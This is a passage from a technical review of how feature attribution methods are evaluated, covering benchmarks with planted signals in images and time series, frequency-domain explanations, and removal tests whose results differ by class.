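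Yang and Kim also varied how much the object revealed about the scene. If dogs appear only in bamboo forests, a network can recognise the forest by the dog. Zhou, Booth and colleagues object that the network could still rely on the forest alone, so in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) they changed the labels as well as the images. Yang and Kim's results partly answer this objection. Their network's accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97 per cent with a dog to 78 per cent without one, so it did use the dog. But it still recognised most forests without the dog, so the correct score for the dog in any one image remains unknown.

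### Reassigned labels

Zhou and colleagues start with photographs of two similar bird species. They keep each label with probability r and switch it to the other species otherwise. A network that looks only at the bird can then have an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5, the labels are random and this limit is 50 per cent. The next step is to alter the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every image with a positive label. A network that now reaches 95 per cent must be using the watermark. With 200 test images, the probability of getting at least 95 per cent right by guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

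The network may also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative label. Suppose that positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top, and a faithful map would highlight that space. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every area that any of the alterations could have changed, and calculate the share of the map that falls there:

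Attr% = (sum of |aᵢ| in the altered area) / (sum of |aᵢ| over the whole image).

They trained 100 networks, each on images altered in part by a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Seventy exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, so their maps should have had an Attr% close to 100. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent when the altered area made up 40 per cent of the image, compared with 40 per cent for a random map.

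Attr% is a strict measure, because low scores over a large area add up. If the altered area is a tenth of the image and its pixels each score 1, while all other pixels score 0.1, the Attr% is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 53 per cent. A person would probably still find the altered area in such a map. The methods' strong dependence on the type of alteration is more worrying. SHAP detected conspicuous watermarks better than faint ones, although faint ones are harder for people to notice without a map. Several methods also found the presence of a watermark more reliably than its absence, so they could mislead a user about the reason for a negative prediction.

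When r is above 0.5, the bird becomes informative again and the network can combine it with the watermark. Zhou and colleagues apply the Shapley value to accuracy and calculate that a perfect classifier should give the altered area a share of at least 1.5 − r, which is 70 per cent when r = 0.8. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its scores for the other alterations did not show this trend.

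### Birds with removable parts

A planted watermark shows where the map should fall, but not how much each of several relevant features should count. Hesse and colleagues address this with rendered cartoon birds. Each of 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen at random from 2,592 possibilities. The training set of 50,000 images includes birds with missing parts, each labelled with every species that matches its remaining parts. Removing a wing during the test therefore produces the kind of image the network was trained on.

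To measure correctness, they remove each part in turn, record the fall in the network's score for the species, and compare these falls with the parts' scores in the map. If ρ is the rank correlation between the two for one bird, the result is the average of

½ + ½ρ,

which is 1 for the same order and 0.5 for unrelated orders. Other tests check whether the parts that a map marks as important are enough for the same prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the maps for two different species highlight the parts that each shares with the bird in the picture.

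Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Integrated Gradients had the best average among the methods that work with any of the networks. Using absolute values made its overall result slightly worse, whereas Hooker and colleagues found in their retraining test that squaring the scores helped. The ranking of the methods changed from one network to another, and all of them did relatively poorly on correctness. According to Hesse and colleagues, the methods can usually find the important areas but cannot reliably measure how important each one is.

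The measure of correctness may be partly responsible. It assumes that each part contributes separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of the network. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species, so four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. I estimate that removing the tail leaves more than one possible species for only about one bird in seven, and removing any other part does so less often. A network that had learned the task perfectly would therefore usually give the same answer with the same confidence after losing one part, just as the output stays the same when either of two sufficient marks is removed from a scan. The falls in its score would then be poor evidence of what decided the prediction.

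### Finding faults in a model

Developers often use attribution maps to look for faults in a model, and researchers can test how well this works by planting faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault: a misleading background, wrong labels in the training data, weights accidentally reset to random values, and test images unlike the training data.

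To create a misleading background, Adebayo and colleagues placed all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest. When shown empty backgrounds, the network chose the animal paired with that background 97 per cent of the time. Its explanation maps gave weight to the background, and they conclude that the methods can reveal this fault. They compared the maps with a mask that covered only the background, and most methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08.

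Zhou and colleagues dispute that mask because they found that a network trained on these data could also reach high accuracy using the animal alone, so a faithful map might highlight both the animal and the background. Adebayo and colleagues also used a second mask, weighted by each method's map of the empty background, which gave much higher similarities, from 0.78 to 0.98. Adding the animal therefore changed the map little, but the original map could still have been wrong.

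The methods did less well with the other faults. To test for wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues switched 10 per cent of the training labels and compared the maps of a mislabelled image with those from a network that had learned the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so the maps would be little help in finding the wrong label. Resetting the upper layers left the maps of guided backpropagation and several related methods almost unchanged, as in the 2018 tests. For pictures of clothing, maps from networks trained on other data often looked similar to those from the network trained on clothing, even when their rankings of the pixels were unrelated.

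Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for three of the models were:

| Method | Sound model | Misleading background | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
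| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same for the sound model and the one that relied on backgrounds. With the other two methods, the median was lower for the faulty model, but some participants still recommended that model. Most said that the map had not highlighted what they expected, so noticing an odd map did not always lead them to reject the model. They rejected the models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may depend more on the maps when they cannot judge the predictions themselves.

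In these tests, the researchers knew what signal they had planted. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concludes that explanation methods can often confirm a misleading signal that the user already suspects, but seem poor at revealing an unexpected one. This is a serious limitation, because a developer who suspects a watermark can compare predictions with and without it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown signals. However, research in this area compares explanations from models with and without the signal, and a developer usually has no model without it.

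### From planted signals to natural photographs

The benchmarks differ in how well they establish what the network uses:

| Test | Evidence that the network uses the region | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | The question concerns one object | Other objects may affect the answer |
| Pasted objects | Accuracy falls to chance without the object | Only the difference between two networks is known |
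| Reassigned labels, r = 0.5 | High accuracy is impossible without the altered area | The importance of each pixel within the area is unknown |
| FunnyBirds | The score falls when a part is missing | Parts may be redundant |

Reassigned labels provide the strongest evidence about which region an attribution map should highlight. They also make the task artificial, because the network can classify the images by a watermark and ignore the birds. Photographs usually contain many partly redundant clues, and a method that correctly highlights a single decisive clue may still assign the wrong importance to each clue when there are many.

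Yang and Kim accept that success on their data does not guarantee success on natural images, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Grad-CAM's results are a reason for some caution about this argument, because it came last on CLEVR-XAI, where many objects are small, but did best among the map methods with pasted objects, which were a third to half the size of the scene. A method can fail an artificial test because of a detail, such as object size, that matters less in its intended use.

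Making the pictures more realistic does not necessarily improve the test. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured birds, but their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. Hesse and colleagues recommend combining FunnyBirds with tests on natural images. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) does this by using FunnyBirds alongside removal tests.

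Zhou and colleagues suggest planting the signal in the user's own data instead. Before explaining the real model, a developer would train a similar one that is guaranteed to use a known feature, and check whether the chosen method highlights that feature. In their example of an X-ray classifier, the developer could reassign the diagnoses at random, then add a timestamp to the positive scans. If the map misses the timestamp, the developer has little reason to trust the method to find an unknown artefact in the original scans.

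## Why time series are harder, and benchmarks with known important steps

A timestamp on an X-ray is easy to plant and easy to see in a heatmap. In a time series, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), it is often harder to say where a planted signal is, and people are much worse at judging whether a heatmap looks right.

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through several electrode combinations, called leads. A ten-second recording with 12 leads and 500 readings per second has 5,000 time steps in each of 12 channels, or 60,000 numbers. A classifier takes in this grid and returns a score for each class, such as "normal" or "arrhythmia". The attribution map has one score for each number in the grid.

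A forecaster takes a similar grid, the look-back window, but returns future values. In a test from *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026), the window has 96 steps and four channels, and the output is the next 24 values of each channel. One forecast is therefore 96 numbers, each with its own attribution map. *Right on Time* (2024) points out that forecasting often has no single output to explain. A user can explain the sum of the outputs instead, but then a past value that raises one future value and lowers another by the same amount scores zero.

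### What makes series different from photographs

People can't check explanations of most time series by eye, as they can a heatmap laid over a photograph, as Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) note in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. ECGs are a partial exception because cardiologists know what to look for. *TimeSAE* (2026) and *GRAIL* (2026) both treat the QRS complex, the sharp spike that occurs when the heart's main chambers contract, as the correct region for certain abnormal beats. But a network may not use the region a physician would look at. A premature beat is often followed by a longer pause, so a network could recognise it by the pause, and a faithful map would then highlight a nearly flat stretch of the recording. *GRAIL* also uses recordings from engine and semiconductor sensors, but it cannot score localisation on them because nobody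 has marked any region.

Neighbouring values also depend on each other. At 500 readings per second, a QRS complex covers roughly 50 steps, and each value is close to the ones beside it. If occlusion replaces a single reading with the average of its neighbours, the output hardly changes, even in the middle of the spike that decided the prediction. Replacing the reading with zero instead may create a new spike.

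Importance also has two axes, time and channel. A map of an ECG has to show when something important happened and in which leads, and it can mark the right time but the wrong leads, or the reverse.

Finally, the important property may be a latent feature, meaning one that belongs to the whole series. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (Rezaei, Halev and Liu, 2025) includes a task in which a network distinguishes adults from newborns by their heartbeat or breathing. Each sample covers about 25 heartbeats. Newborns' hearts beat faster, but the faster rate is not located in any single beat.

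### Boxes in a grid of noise

The benchmark of Ismail and colleagues focuses on the two axes of a time series, time and channel. Each sample is a grid of 50 time steps by 50 channels, filled with random values. In most of the ten designs, they add 1 to the values in a certain region if the class is positive and subtract 1 if it is negative, so only that region reveals the class. In Middle Box, the region is a rectangle in the middle of the grid, and in Moving Box its position varies between samples. The region covers most channels for a few steps in Rare Time, and a few channels for most steps in Rare Feature. In two other designs, the position of the region determines the class, not the sign of the shift. Each design is combined with seven ways of generating the background, from independent noise to noisy waves, which gives 70 data sets.

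They trained four kinds of network: a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the series step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps; an LSTM with an attention mechanism; a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis; and a transformer. They evaluated ten attribution methods and a random control, and reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95 per cent.

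To score a map, they first select the highest-scoring values that together make up a given percentage of its total score. Two measures then compare the selected values with the planted region:

precision = (score of selected values inside the region) / (score of all selected values),

recall = (score of selected values inside the region) / (score of all values inside the region).

Suppose the region contains four values with scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the selection consists of the 6, the 4 and a value outside the region that scored 5. The precision is 10/15, or 0.67, and the recall is 10/12, or 0.83. Missing the value that scored 0 does not lower the recall. Counting values instead would give a recall of only 0.5, since the selection missed two of the four.

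Ismail and colleagues average both measures over selections from 0 to 100 per cent of the total score. The average recall is a poor measure of a map's quality, because it is 0.5 both for a map with its whole score inside the region and for a map with the same score everywhere. In both maps, selecting a tenth of the total score selects a tenth of the score inside the region.

### Right about the time, wrong about the channel

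The attribution methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted nearly all the channels at those steps, including channels without the signal. Precision was therefore much better for time steps than for channels. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did, and no method was clearly best. For the plain LSTM, removing high-scoring values had about the same effect as removing values at random.

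The same methods did better when a convolutional network for images processed the whole grid as a picture, and when the TCN received a handwritten digit as one channel of 784 steps. With two channels of 392 steps each, the maps became harder to read. Ismail and colleagues conclude that maps fail when time and channels are both present, but they do not establish why.

Part of the reason may be that a TCN combines all the channels in its first layer. If this layer had a single unit that looked at one step at a time, the gradient would be

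∂f/∂xᵢₜ = wᵢ · δₜ,

where wᵢ is the unit's weight for channel i and δₜ is the effect of the unit's response at step t on the output. The pattern across channels would be the same at every step. When the box moves, every channel is informative in some samples, so all the weights are likely to be large and the map highlights every channel at the right time. Real networks have many units and can vary the pattern, but perhaps not enough.

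The results are also less conclusive than they look, because the network may not be using the planted region. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need all the informative values. With independent noise of variance 1, the average of three values in the box identifies the class 96 per cent of the time, and the larger boxes contain at least 875 values.

Values outside the box may also help a network identify the class. In one of the backgrounds, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus new noise of variance 1. The first value inside the box alone identifies the class with about 67 per cent accuracy. Subtracting 0.9 times the value just before the box cancels the inherited noise and raises the accuracy to 84 per cent. That earlier value contains no information about the class by itself, so the benchmark counts any score it receives as an error.

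### Scoring steps first, then channels

Since the methods were better at finding steps than channels, Ismail and colleagues propose a procedure that separates the two, called temporal saliency rescaling. It works with any attribution method:

1. Set all channels at one step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes in all its scores. This sum is the step's time relevance. Repeat for every step.
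2. At each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. This gives the channel's relevance.
3. Multiply the two numbers. Steps below the threshold score zero.

Take two channels, a and b, two steps, and the function

f = a₂² + a₂b₂ + 0.1a₁²,

with a₁ = 1, b₁ = 1, a₂ = 2 and b₂ = 0.5. The gradient map is 0.2 for a₁, 0 for b₁, 4.5 for a₂ and 2 for b₂. Setting step 1 to zero changes the map by 0.2, and setting step 2 to zero changes it by 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. With a threshold of 1, only step 2 remains. Setting a₂ alone to zero changes the gradients to 0.5 and 0, a total change of 6. Setting b₂ alone to zero changes only the first gradient, from 4.5 to 4, a change of 0.5.

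| Value | Gradient | After rescaling | Drop in output when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 4.5 | 6.5 × 6 = 39 | 5 |
| b₂ | 2 | 6.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 | 1 |

Rescaling raises the ratio between the two channels' scores from about 2 : 1 to 12 : 1, which is too high, since removing a₂ lowers the output only five times as much as removing b₂. Because the procedure measures changes in the map rather than in the output, its scores rank the values but do not show how much each contributed. It fails completely when the map is the gradient of a linear model. That gradient is the same for every input, so changing the input never alters the map, and every score is zero.

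For the TCN, Ismail and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | Middle Box, precision | Middle Box, recall | Moving Box, precision | Moving Box, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

Rescaling helped on every measure, but the comparison has no random control. In the versions with large boxes, more than 35 per cent of the values are informative, so a map with equal scores everywhere would have a precision above 0.35. If the averages refer to those versions, the rescaled gradient is barely better than such a map on Middle Box and worse on Moving Box. Rescaling also improved the example maps of most methods, but not those of SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, which add random noise.

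The procedure takes a lot of computation. For the ECG with 5,000 steps and 12 leads, keeping a tenth of the steps requires 5,000 + 500 × 12 = 11,000 maps to explain one prediction. A faster version scores steps and whole channels separately and needs 5,012 maps.

### Newer benchmarks and the same old doubt

Later benchmarks have added more distractions, but they do not always establish what the network uses. *AnchorMoE* (2026) hides one or two short wave shapes in four channels of noise and counts only these shapes as correct. One of its data sets also adds a weak shift to the whole last channel. This shift depends on the class too, so a network may well use it, although it does not count as correct.

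For forecasting models, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) suggests a more reliable test, which is to explain a linear model whose coefficients are known. Each coefficient is the exact effect of one past value on one future value, so an explanation is wrong if it connects two values whose coefficient is zero. This provides ground truth about the model itself, not just about the data. However, an explanation method that succeeds on a linear model may not succeed on a deep network.

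### A wave has no important moment

All these benchmarks assume that the signal occurs at particular time steps. In *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) generated series whose class depended either on a short distinctive segment, called a shapelet, or on a latent feature, such as the dominant frequency or the trend, that is not confined to particular steps. They tested Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs, and concluded that saliency methods fail systematically when the class depends on a latent feature.

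The longer follow-up, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), has four experiments with shapelets and six with sums of sine waves, in which the class depends on frequency, phase (how far the wave is shifted in time) or amplitude. The networks generally learned the latent features well. A convolutional network was right 96 per cent of the time on frequency but only 62 per cent on shapelets, so poor learning does not explain why the maps for frequency were uninformative. An exception was the LSTM on phase, which was right only 52 per cent of the time and so had learned little for a map to explain.

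A single wave shows why the time axis gives no correct answer here. Let the series be a cosine with a frequency of either 1 or 4 cycles per second and an unknown phase, sampled every 0.05 seconds without noise. A network has to name the frequency. One value is not enough, since both waves pass through every value between −1 and 1. But any three neighbouring values satisfy

xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₊₁ = 2 · cos(ω) · xₜ,

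where ω is the angle the wave advances per step, 18 degrees for the slow wave and 72 for the fast one. Unless xₜ is zero, dividing by 2xₜ reveals the frequency. Around a peak, the slow wave reads 0.951, 1, 0.951 and the fast one reads 0.309, 1, 0.309, so the result is 0.951 or 0.309.

Any other three neighbouring steps would work equally well. One network could use the first three steps, another the last three, and a third an average over the whole series, and all three would classify every clean wave the same way. But a faithful map of importance over time would be different for each network. The experimenter therefore cannot mark any step as the important one, even though they know exactly what distinguishes the classes.

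### Attribution to frequencies

One can instead ask how much each frequency mattered. The Fourier transform F rewrites a series x as a list z = F(x) of coefficients, one for the strength and phase of each frequency, and the inverse transform F⁻¹ recovers the series. *Explanation Space* (2024) places the inverse transform in front of the trained network M:

M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z)).

The new model gives the same predictions without retraining the network, but its inputs are frequencies, so any attribution method can score them. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) does the same for LRP by passing the relevance of the time steps back through one more layer. *FreqRISE* (2024) blanks out random sets of frequencies and scores each frequency by the average class probability when that frequency is kept. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025)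 uses wavelets, short wave-like pieces with both a position and a scale, so its maps keep some information about when a pattern occurred.

*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extended Integrated Gradients to such transforms, including those with complex numbers, and proved that the scores still add up to the change in output. Kechris and colleagues built a small network by hand to tell waves of about 1 cycle per second from waves of about 4. One filter passes the slow waves and the other the fast ones, and the network averages the positive part of each filter's output. If a wave has amplitude a and the filter multiplies it by b, this average is ab/π. The map over time highlighted points at regular intervals, and it is hard to guess the mechanism from them. The map over frequencies assigned the whole ab/π to the wave's single frequency.

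This is easier to read, but it is a weak test of the method. All the other frequencies have a coefficient of zero, which is also their baseline value, so they score zero whatever the network does, just as black fur does when the baseline is black.

### Choosing between time and frequency

Rezaei and colleagues argue that users often need both the time map and the frequency map. In their synthetic example, a series contained both a shapelet and a dominant frequency. The time map showed the shapelet and the frequency map showed the frequency, so a user with only one map would have missed half the explanation.

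To detect such cases they use the uncertainty principle from physics and signal processing. If a series of N steps has N_t non-zero values and its Fourier transform has N_f, then

N_t · N_f ≥ N.

A short event contains many frequencies, and a pure frequency lasts for the whole series. So if, for N = 100, a time map is concentrated on five steps and the frequency map on four frequencies, the product is only 20 and the two maps cannot be showing the same feature. (Real maps are rarely exactly zero anywhere, so the actual test uses a version of the rule that tolerates small values.)

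With a ResNet, DeepLIFT broke the rule for 76 per cent of the samples in one class that contained both features, and for at most 2 per cent of those that contained only one. In the other class, it never broke the rule for samples with both features. LIME broke it in at least 78 per cent of cases, even for samples with a single feature, so a violation may reflect the explanation method rather than the model's use of two features. The gradient never broke it for this network, and could not have, because by the chain rule the gradient with respect to frequencies is the Fourier transform of the gradient over time, apart from scaling.

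### Testing frequency maps

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) uses series with signals planted at known frequencies. The series imitate the tones of a telephone keypad, where each of 12 keys sounds two frequencies at once. The two tones occupy two cells in a grid of 33 frequencies by ten time windows. The series also contain noise and up to four irrelevant frequencies, which may be just as loud. One tone identifies only the key's row and the other only its column. This design is better than a large box full of redundant values because a network needs both tones to name the key.

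The researchers measured the share of the two highest-scoring cells that were correct. LRP averaged 84 per cent, *FreqRISE* 93 per cent and their own method, XACT, 97 per cent. XACT learns a mask that keeps as few cells as possible while preserving the prediction. Random scores would average 0.6 per cent, so all three methods work well here. XACT's lead is less certain, because the researchers tuned its settings but ran the other two with settings from earlier papers. On recordings of sleep and of spoken digits, where nobody knows the correct cells, no method was best on every measure.

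Kechris and colleagues compared time and frequency maps on a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. Deleting the 3 per cent of frequencies ranked most important changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, and deleting the top 3 per cent of time steps changed it by 10. They take such results as evidence that frequency maps can be more faithful. However, a regular pulse has most of its energy in a few frequencies, so deleting 3 per cent of them removes far more of the signal than deleting 3 per cent of the steps. Deleting random frequencies would have been a useful control. They did include a random control for a network that detects epileptic seizures, after splitting the brain recording into independent sources. Keeping only the top-ranked source changed the seizure probability by 0.07, compared with 0.44 for a random source.

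Maps over the cepstrum (a second transform, applied to the logarithm of the Fourier coefficients) scored higher for faithfulness than maps over frequencies on four of five other data sets, and lower on the fifth. The user therefore has to choose a transform as well as a baseline. For an ECG, time is the natural choice for studying one premature beat, and frequency for studying the heart rate. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can still produce a clean-looking map, which may mislead the reader.

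## Removal tests on time series

Nobody has marked the important time steps in most real time series, so researchers usually rely on removal tests. Time series have no default replacement value like the grey used for photographs, because zero is close to the resting level of an ECG but an impossible reading for body temperature. A replacement can also resemble one of the classes the network has learned, which makes the test result depend on the class.

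### What to put in place of a reading

In 2019, Schlegel and colleagues were the first to apply removal tests to time series classifiers. They measured the change in accuracy under four kinds of replacement, including zero and the mean. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, review what followed and test most of the replacements in common use. To see what each one does, take the short series (0, 1, 4, 1, −1), whose mean is 1, and suppose that the test overwrites the peak of 4:

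| Replacement | New value | Effect on a longer stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A flat line, often with a jump at each end |
| Mean of the series | 1 | A flat line at the average level |
| Local mean (here, of the value and the two before it) | 1.67 | Spikes shrink, but slow trends remain |
| Gaussian noise | A random draw with the series' own mean and spread | Jagged changes that the original may lack |
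| Uniform noise | Any value from −1 to 4 | The same, with more extreme values |
| Sign flip | −4 | Peaks become troughs of the same size |
| Inversion (maximum minus value) | 0 | The series turns upside down, and a quiet stretch at 0 becomes a plateau at 4 |

Some of these replacements remove little information. If a network recognises a wave by its frequency, flipping the sign of the whole wave does not change that frequency. Replacing values with zero is the same as replacing them with the mean in the UCR archive, a standard collection of test data in which each series has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

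In 2023, Schlegel and Keim tried 16 ways of replacing the removed values and counted how many samples changed their predicted label. As Baer and colleagues report, at most about 60 per cent did for most data sets, whichever replacement the test used. Arithmetic may explain part of this result, rather than a failure of the maps or the replacements. If a test overwrites whole series with zeros, every sample becomes the same flat line, and the network gives all of them the same label. Samples that already had this label cannot change. With two equally common classes, half of the samples therefore change, regardless of how good the map is. Partial removal can exceed this limit, since the replaced values may push some samples towards one class and some towards the other.

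Evaluators must also choose whether to overwrite single values or whole stretches. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) tested nine attribution methods both ways, overwriting either the highest-scoring values wherever they are or a connected stretch around the highest score. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM did best in the single-value test but comparatively poorly in the stretch test. Löffler and colleagues suspect that the important values in many series do not form a single block.

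How the network was trained affected the two versions differently. A little dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved the scores for single values. A penalty on the squared weights improved the scores for stretches on two data sets of engine noise. The networks were often similarly accurate, so a change in training that barely affects accuracy can make a method look more or less faithful.

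### Training on gaps and pooling the tests

In their InterpretTime framework, Turbé and colleagues included perturbed series in the network's training so that overwritten series would differ less from the training data. Serramazza and colleagues later extended the framework by overwriting series in chunks and averaging over several replacements. In retraining tests such as ROAR, the network tested is not the one that was explained. Training on perturbed series avoids this mismatch, provided the network tested is also the one used to make predictions.

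Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023), in *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*, average over the arbitrary choices instead. Their framework, AMEE, ranks the explanation methods for one data set as follows:

1. Train up to five classifiers of different kinds, called referees, and discard the less accurate ones.
2. Overwrite the steps that an explanation method ranks highest, from none to all of them in stages, and record each referee's accuracy at every stage.
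3. Repeat this with four replacements. These are the mean and Gaussian noise, each computed either from all series at the same time step or from the whole data set.
4. Calculate the area under the accuracy curve for every combination of referee and replacement. A smaller area is better.
5. Rescale the areas within each combination from 0 for the best method to 1 for the worst, average them over the combinations, rescale the averages in the same way, and subtract the result from 1.

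The final number is called Explanation Power. The comparison also includes a random explainer and, for synthetic data, an oracle that highlights exactly the planted region.

A test that uses a single replacement can be unreliable, as the oracle's rankings show. On the hardest of ten synthetic data sets, in which a tenth of the 50 steps carried the signal, the oracle ranked sixth out of ten explainers when the test used only the mean at each time step. It ranked first when the test used all four replacements. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to pooling, but they added the replacements in a fixed order, so it may come from those they added last. On another data set, even the pooled test ranked the oracle (0.94) behind the weights of a linear classifier (1.00).

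A replacement can also change the data too little to tell explainers apart. An earlier framework that added only weak noise gave all ten explainers the same score on four of the data sets, because the model's accuracy did not change.

On real data, random scores sometimes beat an established method. On the Plane data set, they beat five of the eight methods. Nguyen and colleagues recommend discarding any method that does worse than random scores.

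Explanation Power is harder to interpret than it looks. The best method always receives 1 and the worst 0, even if they hardly differ or are all poor. Each combination also counts equally, whether its areas range from 0.60 to 0.62 or from 0.20 to 0.80. The referees are usually not the classifier that a map explains, so a map can be faithful to its own classifier and still score badly because the referees use other time steps. AMEE therefore measures how much the highlighted steps help classifiers in general, which Nguyen and colleagues call informativeness.

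### When positive and negative effects cancel

Removal tests can also go wrong when they rank features by absolute score and look only at the total change in output. Suppose a model computes

f = 0.5 + 0.3a − 0.3b + 0.1c

and all three inputs are 1, so the output is 0.6. A correct map with baseline 0 is (0.3, −0.3, 0.1), and its two largest scores in absolute terms belong to a and b. Setting a to zero lowers the output to 0.3, and setting b to zero raises it back to 0.6. The total change is zero. A faulty map that overlooks b and ranks a and c highest lowers the output to 0.2, so it gets the better score.

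One remedy is to add up the size of the change at every step:

cumulative change = Σₖ |f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)|,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the series after k removals. The correct map now scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the faulty one 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The price is that every fluctuation counts, including those caused by damage to the series. If random replacement values make the output jump up and down, the sum grows even when the removed steps contain nothing of interest. Ranking from the most positive score to the most negative avoids the cancellation without this side effect, but then the test removes b last, and the MoRF curve gives little credit for having found it.

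### Scores that differ by class

Baer and colleagues asked whether removal tests work equally well for all classes. They used four data sets from the UCR archive: FordA and FordB (engine noise, 500 steps), Wafer (sensor readings from chip production, 152 steps) and ElectricDevices (power use, 96 steps). The first three have two classes and ElectricDevices has seven. They trained a ResNet on each data set, as well as an InceptionTime, a convolutional network that detects patterns of several lengths at once. They computed maps with the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and occlusion.

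The test overwrote up to half of each series, 2 per cent at a time, and compared the two removal orders with the degradation score. On average, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP did best, and the gradient was often no better than a random order. Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it also scores a time step by overwriting it.

Scores differed greatly between classes, which the averages did not show. For InceptionTime on FordB, when removed values were replaced with the local mean, the three best methods had clearly positive scores for series in class 1. For class 0, their scores clustered tightly around zero, as they would if the maps contained no information.

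To take such differences into account, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average degradation score D. For two classes with average scores D₁ and D₀,

adjusted score = D − α · ½|D₁ − D₀|,

where α is between 0 and 1. In their example, the test works perfectly for one class and not at all for the other, so the class scores are 1 and 0. The average is 0.5, which looks moderately good. With α = 1, the penalty is also 0.5, and the adjusted score is 0.

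The formula has a simpler meaning when α = 1 and the two classes are equally large. Half the sum of two numbers minus half their difference is the smaller number, so the adjusted score is just the score of the worse class. Baer and colleagues sampled 300 series per class, so one can work out the better class's score from their results. These are the scores for occlusion maps of InceptionTime:

| Data set and replacement | Average | Adjusted (worse class) | Better class, calculated |
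|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, local mean | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Wafer, zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| Wafer, Gaussian noise | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.011 |

In the first three rows, almost all of the score comes from one class, so the mix of classes in the test data can decide the result. About 89 per cent of Wafer's test series belong to class 1. With zero as the replacement value, the same maps would have averaged about 0.48 without equal sampling if class 1 is the higher-scoring class, and 0.07 if it is the lower-scoring one.

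Baer and colleagues conclude that the replacements with the best averages often have the strongest class effects. This is true of their data, but partly because a replacement that scores 0.01 for both classes has a low average and no difference between classes. For more than two classes, the penalty is half the average difference over all pairs of classes, so the adjusted score can hide a failure on one class. If six of seven classes score 1 and the seventh scores 0, the average is 0.86 and the adjusted score is still 0.71. Reporting the score of every class would be clearer than reporting either number.

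### A replacement that looks like a class

Baer and colleagues suspect that the network associates the replacement value with one of the classes. For example, a network might report a fault if a series contains a spike and normal operation otherwise. Replacing the spike with zeros changes the output from "fault" to "normal", so a map that highlights the spike scores well. But replacing values in a normal series with zeros leaves the output unchanged in either removal order, so every map of a normal series, however accurate, scores about 0.

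The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Baer and colleagues repeated the test with constant replacements from −2 to 2, and the result depended strongly on the constant. For occlusion maps of InceptionTime on Wafer, the adjusted score was −0.423 with a replacement of −1.5 and 0.056 with a replacement of 1. On FordA and FordB, 0.5 was often the best value. These results are consistent with the idea that different values push the network towards different classes. A more direct check, which takes only one prediction per constant, would be to give the network a series made up entirely of the replacement value and see which class it predicts.

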